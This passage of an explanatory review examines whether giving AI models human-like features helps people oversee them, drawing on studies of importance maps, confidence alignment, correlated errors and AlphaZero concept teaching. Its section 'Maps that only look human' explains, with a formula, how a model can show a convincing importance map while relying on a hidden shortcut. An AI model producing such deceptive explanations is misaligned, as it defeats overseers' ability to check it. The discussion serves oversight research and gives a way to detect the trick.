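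People were right about 56% of the time without help and 61% of the time when they saw the human-guided models' decisions. They were less accurate with the ordinary models' decisions, but the human-guided models were also more accurate than the ordinary ones (60% against 50%), which could explain the difference. Importance maps did not raise people's accuracy, even when the maps closely resembled the areas people marked. When people saw a map along with the decision, they agreed with the model more often but were less accurate than when they saw the decision alone.

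Boyd and colleagues do not report how many of each model's errors people caught. Because there were only two possible answers, we can calculate this from people's accuracy, the model's accuracy and how often they agreed. On one subset of the pictures, people were right on about 56% of the human-guided models' errors and 50% of the ordinary models' errors. This is weak evidence that shared features help people catch errors, because people agreed slightly less with the human-guided models on that subset. In the main experiment, they agreed with the human-guided models 60% of the time and the ordinary models 50% of the time, and more agreement could mean they caught fewer errors.

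In other studies too, agreement with a model is a poor measure of how well people catch its errors. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that people agreed with a model more when it showed them the concepts behind its answer and let them correct those concepts. In the non-expert part of the study, even the less accurate model was right 96.4% of the time, so people who agreed more were mostly agreeing with right answers.

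### Learning from a model

People may learn more from a model that groups things as they do. *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 480 people, with a simple computer program as the teacher. Each person saw a grid of blank squares or stick-figure dinosaurs that belonged to hidden categories. The teacher labelled one example from each category, and the person had to label the rest.

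The teacher chose its examples from its own copy of the grid. In some conditions, the researchers shuffled that copy, so items close together for the teacher were far apart for the student. An example from the middle of a category on the teacher's grid could then be at the category's edge on the student's. Representational alignment measured how closely the two grids matched.

People generally did better with better-aligned teachers. A teacher with a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8 produced about the same results as an error-free teacher with an alignment of 0.3. The pattern was less clear when the categories were columns of the grid, perhaps because people did not expect categories to have that shape.

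However, every teacher in the experiment labelled its examples correctly, so no student learned from a teacher with a 40% error rate. The researchers estimated the effect of errors afterwards by changing some of the true labels at random and marking the students' answers again. This method cannot capture how wrong labels might confuse students or make them stop trusting the teacher.

Learning from a model is also different from overseeing it, because an overseer needs evidence from outside the model to tell when it is wrong. The students knew nothing about the categories except what the teacher gave them, so the best they could do was believe the teacher. If a well-aligned teacher makes a mistake, its students may learn the mistake more thoroughly.

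### Matching confidence

A model's stated confidence could help an overseer decide which outputs to check, but only if it fits with the overseer's own confidence. Suppose 80% of patients have cancer when a doctor and a model both put the chance at 60%, but only 50% do when both put it at 70%. A doctor who sensibly treats higher numbers as stronger evidence will make the wrong choice for one of these groups.

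Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, measure the problem by the largest such reversal:

maximum alignment error = max [P(Y = 1 | a, h) − P(Y = 1 | a′, h′)], where a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′

Y = 1 means the patient has cancer, a and a′ are levels of the model's confidence, and h and h′ are levels of the doctor's. In the example, the error is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

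The researchers tested the effect with a card game. In each round, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random would be red or black. They then saw an AI's estimate of the chance of red and could change their guess. The researchers recruited 703 people, of whom 302 only supplied data for adjusting the AI and the other 401 formed four groups.

The researchers gave three groups of players the same AI and varied alignment by changing which cards the players saw. When a player's first guess was the less likely colour, players in the two better-aligned groups ended up choosing the more likely colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the third group. The better-aligned players also disagreed with the AI more often, which gave it more chances to correct them.

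This comparison changed the players' evidence, but a developer can usually change only the model, so the fourth group is more relevant. Its players saw cards chosen the same way as in the worst-aligned group, but the researchers adjusted the AI's estimates to better fit people's confidence. This improved results by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for an improvement was strong when the first guess was right but weak when it was wrong.

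Aligned confidence might also make it easier to learn when to rely on a model (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*). Suppose a doctor has four levels of confidence and a model has 100. Without alignment, the doctor may have to learn the right decision for each of the 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, the doctor needs only one threshold for each of their own four levels, and acts on the model's confidence when it is above that threshold. The researchers tested this on data from two earlier experiments with people, but a computer program did the learning, so it is still unknown whether people would learn faster.

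None of this requires shared features. Developers can adjust a model's confidence after training without changing what it responds to in an image.

### Predicting a model's answers

People might also oversee a model better if they understood it well enough to predict its answers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether importance maps help people do this. The 1,150 participants studied images with a network's answers, and most also saw a map for each image. They then predicted the network's answers to new images without maps.

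In the first of three tasks, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. In the third, a network often confused two kinds of fox, and half the images were ones it had got wrong. The table shows how much more or less accurate people's predictions were than those of people who trained without maps.

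| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | +34% | +10% | −10% |
| SmoothGrad | +20% | +13% | −7% |
| Plain gradient | +6% | +13% | 0% |

Some maps clearly helped with the first two tasks, but none of the six methods tested made a significant difference with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that knowing the location helps little when the highlighted parts of the two animals look alike.

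The study scored people on matching the network's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Someone who learns that snow leads the network to label an image "wolf" can catch an error only if they can also recognize a husky. With the leaves, a non-expert could predict every answer without knowing which were wrong.

Shared features could make a model easier to predict but harder to correct. If a model made the same judgements as its overseer, the overseer could predict every answer by answering the question themselves. But they would also miss every error, because they would make the same errors.

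### More shared mistakes

The first possible cost of shared features is therefore that people and models will make more of the same mistakes. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, calculate the effect in a simple mathematical model. A person and an AI each have a set of equally informative cues, and s is the share of the AI's cues that the person also has. If the two are equally accurate and the person gives them equal weight, their formula reduces to

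team accuracy = Φ(z · √(2 / (1 + s)))

Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below z, and z is chosen so that this share equals the accuracy of the expert or the model alone. If each is right 80% of the time, z is 0.84. Together they are right about 88% of the time if they share no cues, 83% if they share half, and 80% if they share all.

An AI's help can even make people less accurate if they count the same evidence twice. Suppose the AI has only half of the person's cues and no others. A person who treats its answer as new evidence then drops from 80% accuracy to about 79%. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Kong and colleagues analysed data from 643 people who answered questions with help from GPT-4o or a smaller model, but there was too little overlap to show whether people double-counted. A bigger problem was that people gave the AI only about a quarter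 of the weight it deserved.

Knowing when to trust a model may also help people less when their errors overlap with the model's. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that seeing a model's confidence helped people judge when to trust it but did little to improve their decisions, possibly because people and the model tended to err on the same cases. Some overlap arises without special training. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared several kinds of image model on distorted pictures and found that vision-language models had the most consistently human-like errors.

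People and models can share features without sharing all their errors. Radiologists apply their cues inconsistently, so a model that used the same cues more consistently could correct some of their lapses. That consistency helps less when the radiologist has to correct the model.

Another reply is to use two models. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) assumes that people ignore advice when they are confident, but that disagreement in those cases makes them less willing to take advice when they are unsure. Suppose that, in the unsure cases, a person alone is right half the time and a model is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that the person follows the model's advice in the same share of unsure cases as the share of their confident judgements it agrees with. If the model agrees with 60% of those judgements, the person is right in 68% of the unsure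 cases. If it agrees with 90%, the person is right in 77%.

Amin and colleagues therefore train one model to agree with people where those people are confident and another to be accurate where they are not, then switch between the two. In simulations based on real data about people's accuracy and confidence, this raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard model, but no one used the system to make decisions. People would also come to trust the system partly because it agrees with them, including when they are confidently wrong, which is a serious drawback for oversight.

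### Losing useful signals

The second possible drawback is that the model loses signals people don't use, such as the tumour cells near fat in bowel cancer. Kong and colleagues recommend the opposite approach, training models to supply what people lack.

Developers do not have to choose entirely between accuracy and human-like features. Liu and colleagues tested their method on pictures of invented insects, whose class depended on head and body size but not on the tail or texture. They used a computer program to simulate a person's similarity judgements. The human-like network learned to predict these judgements and still classified the insects perfectly, as the ordinary network did. Results improved further when they left out judgements that conflicted with the correct classes.

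But the network's accuracy did not always help the simulated person. When that person judged similarity by all four properties, they classified perfectly using examples from the human-like network and with 92.9% accuracy using examples from the ordinary network. When they noticed only the tail and texture, their accuracy was 75.9% with the human-like network's examples and 75.3% with the ordinary network's. A model can keep a useful signal that people ignore, but they still won't be able to check it.

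### Maps that only look human

A model can also produce a human-like importance map while relying on other features. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations* (2019), Heo, Joo and Moon retrained image networks with a penalty on their importance maps, which changed the maps drastically with little loss of accuracy. Shared-feature training often uses a penalty of the same form, so a closer match between the model's map and a human's does not prove that the model's features have changed.

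A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network's score for a mole depends only on ink, and that two neighbouring pixels in the mole, x₁ and x₂, are equally bright in every real photograph. A developer could change the score to

S(x) = ink(x) + k · (x₁ − x₂)

The added term is zero for every real photograph, so no diagnosis changes. But the gradient is now k at x₁ and −k at x₂. If k is large, a gradient map will highlight the mole, as a dermatologist would expect, although the network still relies on ink. Real photographs contain many regularities that training could exploit similarly.

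People can be misled without any tampering. Liu and colleagues warn against using one model to make a prediction and a second model, trained to imitate human similarity judgements, to pick the examples that support it. The examples would look convincing but have nothing to do with the prediction. They call this "persuasion rather than justification".

The remedy is to change the feature and check whether the score changes, instead of relying on the map. In the ink example, removing the ink changes the score, but darkening the whole mole does not.

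### Teaching people the model's features

Developers could teach people what the model has learned instead of making the model more human. The best-known attempt used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in the program's internal numbers. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

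They compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with weaker sequences it had considered. For each comparison, they searched for a list of weights v, with as few large entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the program's internal numbers for positions in the preferred and weaker sequences. A list that meets this condition may represent an idea behind the preferred moves. The researchers kept only concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero did not know but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because they fitted human games too well.

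Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

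In total, they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The solution to one puzzle was to trade the queen for two less valuable pieces to gain a long-term advantage, which goes against what players usually learn.

Four grandmasters are too few for a firm conclusion, and no comparison group studied other difficult puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves, and that the later puzzles may have been easier. Teaching was also slow and needed some of the best players in the world. Nobody named the concepts, and the researchers were unsure that their own descriptions captured them.

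The grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero, which makes sense because it plays chess better than they do. In medicine, people would first need independent evidence that a model's feature was worth learning.

Overseers who learn that a model uses a feature they don't can add it to their own cues if it is a real sign of disease, though they may then share more of the model's errors. If the feature is a shortcut, they should learn to notice it but not rely on it. For example, a dermatologist who knows that ink raises a network's score can discount a warning about an inked mole and still judge the mole by its border.
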